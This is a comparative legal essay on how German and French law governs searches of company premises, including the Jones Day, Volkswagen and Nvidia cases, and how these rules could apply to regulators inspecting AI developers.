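In BVerfG's *1 BvR 2368/24, 1 BvR 2089/25* (2025), the complainant was suspected of uploading three videos of child sexual abuse to a cloud account in July 2020 and of trying to share them in March 2024. The search order of July 2024 mentioned only the upload. He argued that it should have included everything the investigators suspected at the time. The court dismissed the complaint as inadmissible because he had not shown how his rights might have been infringed. It explained that the order must limit the particular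 search but need not describe the whole investigation. If prosecutors base a search on only one of several acts, the narrower order does not wrong the person concerned.

The complainant's objection to the regional court's reasoning on appeal is harder to answer. The search took place four years after the upload, and the court defended it as proportionate by citing an attempt to share the videos in 2024, although the order did not mention that attempt. The constitutional judges pointed to earlier decisions on adding such reasons later and found that he had not addressed them. An appeal court can therefore repair some of an order's reasoning after the search. It presumably cannot repair a vague description of the evidence in this way, because the officers have already searched the rooms without a proper limit.

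The landscaping case, BVerfG's *1 BvR 1409/25* (2026), concerned limits on the period from which records may be sought. Investigators suspected the managing director, who was still at school, and her father after an anonymous tip and a traffic check in autumn 2023, in which police found two unregistered workers in a company vehicle. The judge in Freiburg allowed officers to look for business records showing the company's jobs and workers, "in particular" payroll accounts, invoices and orders, but did not specify which years the records should come from.

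An order should normally state when the suspected offence took place, but the constitutional judges accepted this one although it gave no period. They reasoned that in business and tax cases, investigators often have solid indications that a firm is breaking the law before they can name a single date or the person responsible. The judge who issued the order had evidently meant to cover the company's entire existence, and adding "since July 2019" would not have helped anyone control the search. Limiting the order to the months of the tip and the traffic check would have excluded most of what the investigators suspected.

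The decision is more generous to investigators than some earlier ones. The judges themselves cite two orders of other chambers, from 2012 and 2017, as taking a different view. They also separate two questions that are easy to run together, namely whether the order is *clear* and whether it is too *broad*. An order can state perfectly clearly that officers may take everything. Whether that is still proportionate is a separate issue, which the judges did not examine because the director had not raised it. A firm that receives a sweeping order would therefore do well to attack its breadth as well as its wording. (Although the judges reviewed only the search of the director's home, nothing in their reasoning on clarity depends on that.)

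Complexity also helps the authorities. In a decision of November 2024, the BVerfG held that an order in a complicated business case with several participants need not discuss every conceivable aspect of the suspicion. An investigation of a large technology company would easily qualify. It is a little odd that the firms with the most data on their premises may therefore receive less detailed orders than other firms.

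The test is stricter where a search would expose information other people gave in confidence. For a law firm, BVerfG's *1 BvR 398/24* (2025) requires a stronger suspicion and better grounds for expecting to find evidence, because the search also affects clients who have nothing to do with the case. In BVerfG's *1 BvR 259/24* (2025), a search of a broadcast editor's premises violated the freedom of broadcasting. He was suspected of supporting a banned association through an online article, but the indications that the association still existed were too vague. An ordinary company cannot claim this extra protection for its own secrets, though it may matter for correspondence with its lawyers.

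When people share premises, it may be unclear whom a search order covers. *Mitgefangen, mitgehangen?* (Schmitz, 2026) reports a Federal Constitutional Court ruling, published on 17 September 2026, that living with a suspect does not in itself justify searching a person's own private space. A month earlier, the Bremen judges had held that people who share a room with the person sought must tolerate a search of that room. The two positions are compatible if common space is treated differently from a flatmate's own space. By analogy, an order against one tenant of a shared data centre should not let officers search another tenant's racks unless the evidence points there too.

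### Six months, and the exception for urgent cases

On 27 May 1997 the Federal Constitutional Court held that a search order loses its force after six months at the latest (BVerfGE 96, 44). The judge has assessed the suspicion on a certain day, and the facts may change. Without a limit, prosecutors could also collect orders in advance and use them when it suited them. Judges can set narrower terms. The Bremen order of 17 August 2026 set the search for a date four days later and named the hour from which it could begin. It allowed officers to search only as far as needed to find the man, and required them to show the order when they arrived.

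Until 2001 the police used the exception for urgent cases so often that in some places it had become the normal procedure. The court restricted it in a judgment of 20 February 2001 (BVerfGE 103, 142). Urgency must follow from the facts of the individual case, not from speculation or from general experience that suspects tend to destroy evidence. Officials may not create the urgency themselves by delaying their application to a judge, and the courts review in full whether the case was urgent.

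A follow-up decision, the BVerfG's *2 BvR 308/04* (2005), requires the state to organise its courts so that officials can reach an investigating judge. Officials must actually try to reach one before they search without an order, and they must promptly and completely record why they went ahead without one. These duties make the exception reviewable, because a judge who looks at the case a year later has little else to go on.

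To claim urgency because digital records might be deleted, an authority would have to point to something specific, such as a message telling staff to wipe a particular drive. Files can always be deleted in seconds, so if the mere possibility were enough, an authority could claim urgency in every case. If inspectors on an announced visit asked for a set of test records and then saw an employee begin to erase them, the situation would very probably be urgent. An authority that has planned a raid for three weeks without applying for an order cannot rely on the same argument.

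### Review after the search is over

The people concerned usually learn about the order when officials show it to them at the door. The Verwaltungsgericht Bremen did not hear the man beforehand, because doing so could have endangered the search, and referred him to a review afterwards. This is normal practice, so the judge has heard only the authority's side when issuing the order.

Courts long tended to reject appeals against completed searches, reasoning that there was nothing left to stop. The Federal Constitutional Court ended this practice in 1997. It held that the person affected must be able to have a search's lawfulness reviewed later, because a search is a serious interference and is usually over before anyone can appeal. In *1 BvR 538/06* (2007), the court applied this principle to a media company. Police had searched the offices of the magazine *Cicero* after it published material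 from a confidential police report. The court held that the authorities may not search a newsroom mainly to identify a journalist's source, and that the lower courts should have reviewed the seizure of editorial material even though investigators had already returned it and kept only copies.

A firm that wins such a review obtains a finding that the search was unlawful, but the authorities can sometimes still use what they found. German courts exclude evidence mainly where officials deliberately ignored the requirement of a judge's order or broke the rules in a similarly serious way. If officials made an honest mistake about urgency, the evidence often remains usable. The judge's check before the search therefore protects a company considerably more than any review after it.

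### Officials who never enter the building

The rules above apply only when someone physically enters the premises. In 2008, the Federal Constitutional Court created a right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems, usually called the IT-system right, to fill the gaps that Article 13 leaves when officials connect to computers remotely. The court derived it from the general right of personality, an unwritten right based on personal freedom and human dignity.

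The BVerfG's main recent decision on the IT-system right, *1 BvR 180/23* (2025), concerns covert access. In an "online search", investigators secretly install software on a suspect's device and read what is stored there. The court explained that the right protects people against the state compromising a system they use as their own, which exposes everything on it at once. If the software also captures ongoing communication, the statute authorising the search must also satisfy Article 10 of the Basic Law, which protects the secrecy of telecommunications.

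The law journal EuGRZ (2025) records that the court largely upheld the surveillance powers in the code of criminal procedure but struck down parts of section 100a, on intercepting communications at the device. Investigators may no longer use that method for offences with a maximum sentence of three years or less. The provision on online searches broke the naming rule in Article 19 because it restricted Article 10 without naming it, but it remains in force until parliament corrects it. A law on remote inspections would therefore have to name Article 10 as well as Article 13 if it also let officials read messages in transit.

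The 2025 ruling does not deal with open access. If a statute required an AI developer to give inspectors an account to query a model, the developer would know about it and could see what they did. This is much milder than spyware, and nothing in the ruling suggests that it needs the same safeguards.

It is also doubtful that companies can invoke the IT-system right. The right rests partly on human dignity, which companies do not have, so it may belong only to natural persons. But the Federal Constitutional Court held in 2007 that companies can rely, within limits, on the right to control information about themselves, which comes from the same source. It based this on the general freedom of action, not on dignity. The same reasoning seems able to cover the IT-system right, and a company's servers can be compromised as thoroughly as a private laptop. However, the court does not appear to have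 extended the right to companies, so it would be risky for a company to base its case on it.

A company would have a stronger claim under Article 10, which protects its communications, or under the freedom of occupation in Article 12, which protects its trade secrets. Unlike Article 13(2), neither article requires a judge to order the measure. For online searches in criminal cases, parliament has added that requirement by statute and assigned the decision to a panel of the regional court. A law that gave a regulator remote access to a company's systems might also have to require a judge's order if the access were secret or very extensive, but this would follow from proportionality and not from an express rule in the constitution.

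## Which companies can invoke the German right

Article 13 does not protect every company with an office in Germany, because Article 19(3) of the Basic Law covers only domestic legal persons. This restriction is important here because many leading AI developers have their headquarters in the United States.

A company's legal form rarely prevents it from invoking the right. The term "legal person" also covers partnerships and other groups without full legal personality if they have a stable structure, exist for the long term and can hold at least some rights under ordinary law.

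### The company and the people who work there

The right belongs to whoever is entitled to use the rooms, so a firm that rents its offices holds it and the landlord does not. Employees do not hold it, and managers usually do not either, as the landscaping case confirmed.

People who use a room at work as a private retreat are an exception, but they have to explain concretely why the search affected their own privacy. The BVerfG is willing to assume that it did when a managing director is also the company's only shareholder. The landscaping company's director did not benefit because she had not told the court who owned the shares or how she used the offices. The founder of an AI start-up could no longer rely on this assumption once an investor takes a stake, and should then make sure that the company itself appeals.

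### The Jones Day search

The leading case on foreign firms began in September 2015, when Volkswagen hired the American law firm Jones Day because US authorities were investigating manipulated diesel emissions. The firm's lawyers, some from its Munich office, reviewed documents and conducted more than 700 interviews across the Volkswagen group. In January 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $2.8 billion.

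Prosecutors in Munich then opened a fraud investigation into engines made by Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, and wanted to see what Jones Day had found about them. The local court ordered a search of the firm's Munich office, although nobody suspected the firm of anything. On 15 March 2017 investigators took 185 folders and copied a large amount of data, some of it from a server in Belgium.

Volkswagen, Jones Day and three of its lawyers complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. In July 2017 the court had the material sealed, and in BVerfG's *2 BvR 1287/17, 2 BvR 1583/17* (2017) it considered it possible that Jones Day counted as a domestic firm because of its German office. But on 27 June 2018 it turned down all five complaints, as the Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints relating to the search of a law firm* (2018) explains in English.

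Jones Day could not invoke the right because it is a partnership under Ohio law and had not shown that it was run from Germany or another EU country.

According to BVerfG's *2 BvR 1562/17* (2018), the three lawyers failed for a different reason. Two were employees, and the third was a partner, who could not invoke Article 13 alone because partners hold the right to use the firm's rooms only jointly. Investigators had taken 59 of the folders from the lawyers' own offices and copied one lawyer's "Diesel" email folder, which held more than 15,000 messages. But none of the lawyers had described his office as a private retreat. They relied on their position as lawyers and their clients' trust, which in the court's view concerned only the firm.

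Although Volkswagen is a German company, the BVerfG declined in *2 BvR 1405/17, 2 BvR 1780/17* (2018) to examine the search under Article 13 at Volkswagen's request, because investigators had searched its lawyers' offices, not its own. The court accepted that reading the files affected Volkswagen's right to control information about itself, since the company had commissioned the work and could suffer if business secrets came out. But it found this interference justified because the suspicion was strong, the alleged offences were serious and the interviews were important evidence. It also feared that companies would move evidence to their lawyers if every client's files were immune.

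As a result, nobody could invoke Article 13 against the search of an office where more than 30 lawyers worked. This outcome is uncomfortable, although each step follows from the rules. Jones Day had argued that if the state can intrude on a German office, that office must have a matching right. The federal prosecutor general replied that this would replace the test of where a firm has its seat with one of where it has a branch. The prosecutor's argument seems stronger, at least on the text. German police nearly always search premises in Germany, so if the location of the search were enough, the word "domestic" would exclude almost nobody.

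The Volkswagen order also matters to AI developers that rent their computing power. If officials search a cloud provider's data centre, a developer whose models run there is in much the same position as Volkswagen, because its data are in rooms that belong to someone else. A developer that rents its own locked room in the building has a better claim, because it is arguably the one entitled to use that room.

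### How the court decides whether a firm is domestic

Whether a company can invoke the right depends on where it has its seat, meaning the actual centre of its activity. If it works in several countries, the BVerfG looks for its principal office, which *2 BvR 1287/17, 2 BvR 1583/17* (2018) describes as the place where the company's highest management body takes most of its decisions, or where managers turn the fundamental decisions into day-to-day business.

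Jones Day said that its principal office was not in Ohio but never said where it was. The court thought it very unlikely that the office was in Germany, since only three of the firm's more than 40 offices were there and only about 500 of its 2,500 lawyers worked in Europe. It added that the firm would also have failed the other tests some scholars prefer, because its founders had set it up under foreign law and nothing suggested that Germans controlled it.

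The firm's best precedent was BVerfG's *2 BvR 1036/08* (2009). Prosecutors investigating tax evasion through film funds had searched two German offices of a law firm that had advised on the funds. They wanted, among other things, to see how the firm had advised other clients and infer from that how it had advised the suspects. The court held that the searches violated Article 13. The searched firm was a partnership under English law with about 570 lawyers in Germany and more than 1,900 elsewhere, yet the court treated its complaint like that of a domestic firm because the searches had directly affected the two offices, and each office was organisationally independent and a centre of the firm's activity in Germany.

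Jones Day could not show that its Munich office was independent. In its first submissions, the firm did not mention whether the office could hire staff, choose its line of business or spend its own budget. It later explained that the local partner in charge managed the office under the supervision of the firm's managing partner and in coordination with regional partners, which the court took as evidence against independence. The partner in charge of Germany, not the partner in charge of Munich, signed the authorisation for the firm's constitutional lawyers.

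The court left open whether the 2009 criteria can help a firm from outside the EU. The English firm came from what was then a member state, so a court could limit that decision to EU firms. An American branch might therefore still qualify despite Jones Day's defeat, but it would need much better evidence, and a court would have to apply the criteria to non-EU firms.

### Companies from other EU states

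On 19 July 2011 the Federal Constitutional Court extended the basic rights to companies with their seat in another EU state (BVerfGE 129, 78). The complainant was an Italian furniture maker in a copyright dispute. According to the headnote of BVerfG's *1 BvR 1916/09* (2011), the EU treaties widen the scope of the German rights, because the internal market freedoms and the ban on discrimination by nationality take precedence over national law. The court reached this result without claiming that "domestic" means "European". A company must also have a sufficient link to Germany to justify treating it like a German one.

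Jones Day hoped to use a 1954 treaty in the same way. In it, Germany and the United States agreed to treat each other's companies like their own, including when officials enter their premises. But the German statute approving the treaty ranks below the constitution and cannot change it. The BVerfG read the treaty's promise of equal access to the courts as covering only the ordinary courts, and found no integration between Germany and the United States resembling that in Europe.

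### Four AI companies

A start-up that its founders run from Munich is domestic and can invoke Article 13 in its own name. This should also be true if it is incorporated in Delaware, since the test is where the managers work, not where the company is registered.

A French developer with an office in Berlin can itself invoke the German right because it has its seat in the EU, so it does not need to show that the office is independent. A search of its own rooms in Berlin would very probably be a sufficient link to Germany.

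A US laboratory whose German office is only a dependent branch is in a position close to that of Jones Day. The office has no legal existence of its own, so the complainant is the American company. If managers in California decide on hiring, budgets and research, the branch will fail even the 2009 criteria.

The same laboratory is in a much better position if it runs its office through a German subsidiary, because the subsidiary is a separate legal person. BVerfG's *EPA* (2022) repeats that the nationality of the people behind a company is irrelevant. This formula mentions natural persons, not parent companies, but it would be strange to treat an American parent company differently from an individual American shareholder.

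The location of the subsidiary's management is a greater risk. A parent company usually sets its subsidiary's strategy, and that alone should not make the subsidiary foreign if German managers carry out the strategy, especially under the second description of a principal office. But if the only managing director lives in San Francisco and decides everything from there, the authorities could argue that the subsidiary is German only on paper.

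A subsidiary controlled by a foreign *state* is less certain to be able to invoke the right, since German public bodies generally cannot invoke basic rights. In its 2016 ruling on the nuclear phase-out, the Federal Constitutional Court let a German company in the Vattenfall group, which the Swedish state owns, rely on the right to property. The court called this an exception and based it on EU law, so a laboratory owned by a state outside the EU could not count on the same treatment.

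A US laboratory can thus obtain the protection of Article 13 fairly easily by founding a German company, putting the lease in that company's name and letting its directors make real decisions in Germany. This protects the subsidiary's rooms, but the parent still cannot bring a constitutional complaint about its own data on the subsidiary's servers, because foreign companies cannot invoke the right to control information either.

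### What a firm outside Article 13 still has

A firm that cannot invoke the constitutional rule on judges still benefits from the statutes that repeat it. The code of criminal procedure and the competition act require a judge's order for a search regardless of who occupies the premises, and the Munich prosecutors obtained one for Jones Day. This protection is less secure because parliament can amend a statute by simple majority. For inspections without a judge, such a firm cannot rely in a constitutional complaint on the four conditions the constitutional court set in 1971, but officials still need statutory authority to enter. If a German competitor persuades the court to strike down the statute granting that authority, the firm benefits too.

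Foreign firms can also bring ordinary appeals, and Jones Day gained more from these than from its constitutional complaint. In June 2017 the regional court in Munich ordered the prosecutors to return the files from the Belgian server and destroy any copies. That August the prosecutors also gave back the "Diesel" emails after finding that they came from the same server. A firm can challenge the copying of its data separately from the search, for example if investigators took much more than the order covered.

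Foreign companies can invoke two procedural rights in a constitutional complaint. Article 101 of the Basic Law guarantees that the judge designated by law will decide the case, and Article 103 guarantees a hearing. These rights must benefit every party to proceedings. They would help a firm whose arguments a court had ignored, but not one that objects to the search itself.

Finally, there is the European Convention on Human Rights, which contains no general rule like Article 19(3), as *Grundrechtsberechtigung juristischer Personen (Art. 19 Abs. 3 GG)*, an article in a German law journal, points out. Jones Day and its lawyers applied to Strasbourg in December 2018, and the court's notice of the case, ECHR's *Kock and Others v. Germany* (2021), identifies Article 8 as the issue. The decision came on 21 November 2024. Pohlmann & Company's *ECHR confirms Federal Constitutional Court in Jones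 Day case* reports that the judges accepted that the search had interfered with Article 8 but found it justified, and rejected the applications as manifestly unfounded. They reasoned that Audi was not the firm's client, that the Munich courts had weighed professional confidentiality properly and that prosecutors could not have obtained the evidence in another way. (The same summary wrongly states that law firms based in other EU countries have no basic rights in Germany. The 2018 order says the opposite, provided there is a sufficient link.)

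The American firm did therefore get the European Court of Human Rights to consider whether the search was justified, but only after nearly six years and under a standard that leaves national courts wide discretion. The court is sometimes stricter. In *Buck v. Germany* (2005), it found that German police had acted disproportionately when they searched a businessman's home and offices over a traffic offence that someone else had allegedly committed.

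French law does not appear to make a comparable distinction by nationality. Neither Article 66 of the French constitution nor the Declaration of 1789 limits its protection to domestic companies, and any party to a lawsuit can ask the court to refer a statute to the Constitutional Council. A US laboratory's branch in Paris should therefore be able to raise the same constitutional objections as a French start-up.

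## How a French judge authorises a search of company premises

French officials need a judge's authorisation to search a company against its will. This rule comes from a dispute over a tax statute. In 1983 the Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel) set out the judge's duties. Parliament added them to the tax procedure code in 1984, and a similar article of the commercial code now governs searches by the competition authority.

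### Why a judge's signature was not enough

Before 1983, French tax officials had no search power of their own for income tax and turnover taxes. They relied on a 1945 ordinance on economic offences, according to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire de décision n° 2010-19/27 QPC* (2010). But an administrative court could annul the procedure if officials had used a power meant for policing prices and competition to look for tax fraud. Parliament therefore gave them their own search power in article 89 of the Budget Act for 1984.

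Article 89 already contained several safeguards. The president of the local court, or an investigating judge acting as deputy, had to authorise the search. A police officer had to attend, along with the occupier or a representative or, failing that, two outside witnesses. The Council also accepted the purpose of the search. It reasoned that because the Declaration of 1789 requires citizens to share the cost of public administration, individual rights cannot excuse tax fraud.

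It rejected the article all the same. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 83-164 DC du 29 décembre 1983* (1983) lists four defects:

- Parliament had not defined the "offences" that could justify a search.
- It had not expressly told the judge to check in concrete terms whether the application was well founded.
- It had not mentioned what the judge could do once the search was under way.
- It required a special authorisation only for premises that served exclusively as a dwelling, so officials could have argued that a general authorisation was enough for everything else.

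The last defect matters most to companies, because the law could be read as allowing a judge to authorise searches of any number of offices and factories in a single document. The Council rejected this, so French law requires an individual decision for business premises as strictly as for other premises.

The second and third defects concern the judge's role. It is unconstitutional for a judge to authorise a search without examining the file and then have no further say in it.

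### The version that passed

Parliament tried again in article 94 of the Budget Act for 1985, now article L. 16 B of the tax procedure code. The new text named the kinds of fraud that could justify a search and required the judge to check each application concretely. The Conseil constitutionnel approved it on 29 December 1984 (84-184 DC). According to its *Commentaire, Décision n° 2021-980 QPC du 11 mars 2022* (2022), it did so because the judge now had effective control over whether each search was necessary, and could follow the search, settle incidents and end it at any time.

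Most of the later amendments strengthened the taxpayer's position. Since 1989 the judge has had to give factual and legal reasons for the decision. In 2000 parliament moved the decision from the president of the court to the liberties judge (*juge des libertés et de la détention*). After the Ravon judgment, it added a right of appeal in 2008.

In 2013 the French parliament tried to let tax officials support their search applications with information of any origin. The Constitutional Council struck this down on 4 December 2013, because a judge could then have authorised a search on the basis of illegally obtained documents. An authority that applied for a search using an AI developer's stolen test records would presumably face the same objection. A report from an employee protected by whistleblower law should be different, since making the report is not illegal.

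### From individual liberty to private life

The 1983 decision rested on the guarantee of individual liberty in Article 66 of the constitution. The Conseil constitutionnel has since narrowed "individual liberty" to cases in which the state detains someone, and moved the protection of the home and private life to Article 2 of the Declaration of 1789. By 2015 the change was complete enough that its *Décision n° 2015-464 QPC* (2015), a case about people who obstruct planning inspectors, dismissed a complaint based on individual liberty as irrelevant.

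Article 66 in its narrow sense gives companies little protection, because a company cannot be detained, but companies can rely on Article 2. In the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2013-357 QPC du 29 novembre 2013* (2013), Wesgate Charters Ltd challenged a law that allowed customs officers to board any ship, in port or at sea, by day or night. The Conseil struck the law down because the people affected had no suitable way to have a court review such a visit.

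The move from Article 66 to Article 2 weakened the judge's position, at least in theory. Article 66 required an ordinary judge to be responsible for the search. Under Article 2, the Council asks whether parliament has struck a fair balance between privacy and another aim, such as fighting tax fraud, and a judge's prior approval is one factor it weighs.

During the state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, prefects, who represent the government in each département, could order searches without asking a judge. In February 2016 the Constitutional Council accepted this on the ground that such searches do not affect individual liberty in the sense of Article 66. But it struck down the power to copy data from computers found during the searches, because no judge had authorised officers to take or read the data. Parliament then required a judge's permission before officials could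 use the copies, and the Council approved that version in December.

In normal times the Conseil constitutionnel still expects a judge to authorise a search. Its *Décision n° 2019-772 QPC du 5 avril 2019* struck down a law that let municipal housing officials have a home opened and inspect it without the occupier's consent or a judge's approval. Even so, the French parliament seems to have slightly more room than the German one to allow searches without a judge, because Article 13(2) of the German Basic Law itself specifies the judge's role. The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Colas Est* limits that room.

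### From the application to the signed order

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Droit de visite et de saisie en matière fiscale* (2022) reprints article L. 16 B, which sets out the tax procedure.

The tax authority applies to the liberties judge of the district in which the premises lie. It must have grounds to presume that a taxpayer is evading tax on income, profits or turnover by trading without invoices, using invoices for transactions that never took place, or knowingly omitting or falsifying entries in the accounts. The application must include all the information the authority has that could justify the visit. If officials want to enter buildings in several districts at once, one judge can authorise all the visits in a single order.

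The judge then has to verify concretely that the application is well founded. The Cour de cassation has held that the judge checks only whether the legal conditions are met, not whether the taxpayer owes the tax or whether a search is a sensible way to proceed. The authority does not have to ask the taxpayer for the documents first. The judge may also authorise a search of premises that do not belong to the suspect, such as those of an accountant or business partner, if relevant documents are likely to be there.

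If satisfied, the judge signs an order that must contain:

- the address of the premises;
- the name and position of the official who applied for the order;
- permission for the officials to ask the people there for explanations;
- a statement that the taxpayer may call a lawyer, although the officials need not wait for the lawyer to arrive;
- the facts and legal grounds that point to fraud;
- the time limit and the route for an appeal.

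Article L. 450-4 of the commercial code sets out a procedure for competition cases similar to the one for tax fraud. The general rapporteur, who heads the investigations of the competition authority (Autorité de la concurrence), can apply for the order in cases of a suspected cartel or abuse of a dominant position. If the suspected conduct is still going on, the application need only contain the indications that give rise to the suspicion.

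Both articles require a suspected breach of particular rules, so neither would help an authority that wanted to know how dangerous a new AI model is. Parliament could create a preventive power, but would have to define it closely. In March 2018 the Council accepted such a power for searches to prevent terrorism. It stressed that the prefect must show serious reasons to believe that a particularly dangerous person with links to terrorism uses the place. The liberties judge must authorise the visit, and must give a second authorisation before officials may use any copied data. A French law on dangerous AI systems could copy this two-stage model, though it would need to define "danger" much more precisely than most debates about AI do.

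### Inside the building

Officials may begin a visit between six in the morning and nine in the evening, and they may stay past nine. On 17 June 2022, a judge in Créteil signed an order for a competition raid on the distributor Logista, which officials began on 23 June. They closed their record of the visit at 2.04 the next morning, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Ordonnance du 05 avril 2023* (2023).

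At the door, the officials tell the occupier or a representative about the order and hand over a full copy. This is usually when the firm first learns of it. The occupier or representative must be present during the search. A police officer also attends, keeps the judge informed and must ensure that the officials respect professional secrecy and the rights of the defence. Only the officials, the occupier or representative, and the police officer may look at documents before seizure.

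During a tax visit, officials may question people on the premises with their consent. In 2025 the Conseil constitutionnel ruled on similar questioning during visits by the financial markets regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers, after a challenge by an association of criminal lawyers. It held that investigators may collect explanations without first mentioning the right to remain silent (*Commentaire, Décision n° 2025-1128 QPC du 21 mars 2025*, 2025). The law firm Vogel & Vogel criticised the decision as a denial of the rights of the defence in *Le Conseil constitutionnel considère que le droit de se taire n'a pas* (2025). The criticism has some force, because employees surprised by a visit may not realise that they can decline to answer. Firms would do well to explain this to their staff in advance.

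A French law makes certain legal advice by a company's own lawyers confidential. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the law with reservations on two points. Its *Décision n° 2026-900 DC du 18 février 2026* (2026) describes the protected documents as legal consultations that contain an opinion or advice. An in-house lawyer's memo on whether a model complies with the law might qualify, but the engineers' report on what the model did in a safety test would not.

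If the taxpayer refuses to let the officials open or read files on a computer, the officials may copy the whole device and seal it. They then have fifteen days to examine it, and the judge can extend this period.

Before leaving, the officials write a record of what they did and found, with an inventory of everything they took. They send the originals to the judge and give the occupier a copy. The tax authority cannot use the information against the taxpayer until it has returned the documents or copies of them.

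The judge may come to the premises, give the officials instructions, and suspend or stop the visit at any time. This power was central to the Council's approval in 1984, but it helps a firm only if somebody tells the judge that something is going wrong. In 2010 several taxpayers complained that the order did not have to explain how to reach the judge, or even give a telephone number. The Council did not examine the complaint afresh, because it had already approved the basic procedure and saw no change of circumstances. In practice, the firm can probably best reach the judge through the police officer, whose task is to keep the judge informed.

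The judge can also extend the operation. If officials find signs during a tax visit that relevant documents are in another building, they can get the judge's permission by any means, such as by telephone, and go there immediately if the matter is urgent.

### Asking for documents without a judge

French officials have long entered workplaces without a judge's approval. Laws of 1874 and 1892 gave labour inspectors access to factories and workshops and let them ask for the registers of children working there. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Visites domiciliaires, perquisitions et saisies dans les lieux de travail* (2014) reprints these laws.

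Competition officials have a comparable power under article L. 450-3 of the commercial code. Between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., they may enter places used for business and demand books, invoices and other professional documents. They may also ask for access to software and stored data. A judge is involved only if someone also lives on the premises and objects to the visit.

On 8 July 2016, the Constitutional Council upheld the power to demand documents in a case brought by the chemicals distributor Brenntag (2016-552 QPC). It reasoned that the officials can take only what the firm hands over voluntarily. They cannot search for documents or use force to obtain them.

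Coercion in the constitutional sense therefore begins when officials themselves open a door or drawer against the firm's will. The threat of punishment does not count as coercion, even though obstructing competition officials carries up to two years in prison and a fine of 300,000 euros. The Council reasoned similarly in the 2015 planning case, when it upheld the offence of obstructing inspectors.

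A manager who hands over documents under threat of prison is hardly doing so voluntarily. Still, the distinction between handing them over and having them seized by force has some practical value. A manager who refuses can explain the refusal to a court later, and the documents stay where they are in the meantime. If officials take them by force, the authority already knows what is in them, whatever a court decides afterwards.

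To enforce an inspection, the French competition authority has to rely on penalties or apply to the liberties judge, whereas a Bavarian authority can enforce one without asking a judge.

The two French powers can overlap during a single raid, because officials searching a building also make requests of the firm. In the Logista case, the competition authority appealed against the Paris ruling, and the Cour de cassation (2024) partly overturned it. The following January, the Cour de cassation (2025) considered a constitutional challenge prompted by the ruling, concerning the position of a firm that receives a request from officials during a visit. A firm should therefore ask on the spot whether officials are requesting a document or seizing it, and have them note the answer in the record.

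### Who writes the order?

The authority usually sends the judge a draft order with its application, and the judge often signs it with few or no changes. Defence lawyers have objected to this for decades, pointing to orders that repeat the application word for word and to judges who signed on the day they received a thick file.

The Cour de cassation has consistently rejected the objection. It treats the reasons and the decision as the work of the judge who signed them, whoever typed the text. It also does not accept the speed of the decision as proof that the judge failed to read the file.

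The presumption has some justification. A judge who has read the evidence and agrees with a well-written draft has no reason to paraphrase it, and a court can hardly investigate what another judge was thinking. But the presumption makes the duty to check concretely almost impossible to enforce directly. A firm that suspects the judge of signing without checking cannot show it, so it has to argue instead that the evidence was too weak for any judge to sign.

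The Constitutional Council is not well placed to correct this, because it reviews the wording of statutes, and the wording of article L. 16 B has been satisfactory since 1984. If judges in some districts do not follow the statute, it is for the ordinary courts to correct them.

Statistics on refusals would help show how closely judges scrutinise applications, but France does not appear to publish them regularly. A very low refusal rate would also be hard to interpret. It could mean that judges sign whatever they receive, or that authorities apply only in strong cases because they expect scrutiny. An authority can also withdraw a weak application after the judge informally raises concerns, then submit a better one, and this would not count as a refusal.

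Because the judge hears only one side, it matters a lot whether the firm can challenge the search later. The Conseil constitutionnel made the possibility of a later challenge a constitutional requirement outside tax law as well. Its *Commentaire, Décision n° 2014-387 QPC du 4 avril 2014* (2014) explains the case, in which police had searched a transport company near Besançon for evidence of labour offences. They used a power that covers undeclared work and is separate from ordinary labour inspections. The president of the local court had authorised the search at the prosecutor's request, after checking that facts supported the suspicion.

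The Council struck the provision down because a firm that the prosecutor never charged could not challenge the order or the search. A defendant could do so in the criminal proceedings. The company's director had been tried and convicted, so he gained nothing from the ruling. The Council kept the provision in force until 1 January 2015 to give parliament time to amend it.

According to the commentary, the remedy also need not be available during the investigation, at least where police take only evidence. A few weeks earlier the Council had been stricter about the seizure of fishing boats, because a boat is valuable and its owner needs it to earn a living. The servers on which an AI developer trains its models are more like the boat than like ordinary business records, so if officials took the machines instead of only copying the files, the developer would have a good argument for an immediate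 remedy.

In a more recent case, the competition authority obtained documents without going through the liberties judge. In April 2018 it opened an inquiry under article L. 450-3 into Legrand, a maker of electrical equipment, after a press report about its pricing. The authority then alerted the Paris prosecutor. A judge in the resulting criminal investigation ordered searches of Legrand companies that September, and in 2021 passed documents from the criminal file to the authority at its request. In October 2024 the authority fined Legrand 43 million euros.

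The Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n° 78 F-D* (2026) found a serious constitutional problem in the authority's power to fine a firm on the basis of such documents when the firm has never been able to challenge the search, because it was either never charged in the criminal case or charged too late. The court referred the rules on criminal searches to the Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel) in January 2026, and the Council took up the question as *Décision n° 2026-1190 QPC* (2026).

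### The raid on Nvidia

Under the competition procedure, officials made an unannounced visit to a firm in the graphics card sector on 26 September 2023, after a liberties judge had authorised it. The Autorité de la concurrence (2023) disclosed the visit the next day without naming the firm. It connected the case with its wider interest in cloud computing, on which it had published an opinion that June. SiliconANGLE's *French antitrust regulator reportedly raids Nvidia's local offices* (2023) reports that the *Wall Street Journal* identified the firm as Nvidia. Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large AI models.

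The authority correctly stressed in its announcement that a raid does not presuppose a breach of the law. The judge has to set out the facts that justify the suspicion, but the order goes to the firm and not to the public. Outsiders can tell how carefully the judge examined the application only if the firm brings a challenge that leads to a published ruling. Nvidia does not appear to have brought such a challenge.

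The investigation that followed was slow. In a mid-2024 study of competition in generative AI, the authority warned that the industry depends on CUDA, the Nvidia software developers use to program the company's chips. On 9 July 2026 the general rapporteur, Umberto Berkani, told reporters that the investigation was nearing its end but gave no date for a decision, according to *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026).

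In this case, the officials could enter quickly and without warning, but nearly three years later the authority had still not decided whether the firm had done anything wrong. A competition authority can tolerate that delay, but a safety regulator that suspects an AI developer of hiding a dangerous test result would need a much faster way to use what it finds.

### Files that are not in the building

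Many of the files that officials want are on servers elsewhere. Since 2012, article L. 16 B has expressly allowed tax officials to seize documents that are "accessible or available" from the premises, including files on servers abroad. The courts had already read the older text this way, for example in a 2012 case involving Google's French and Irish companies.

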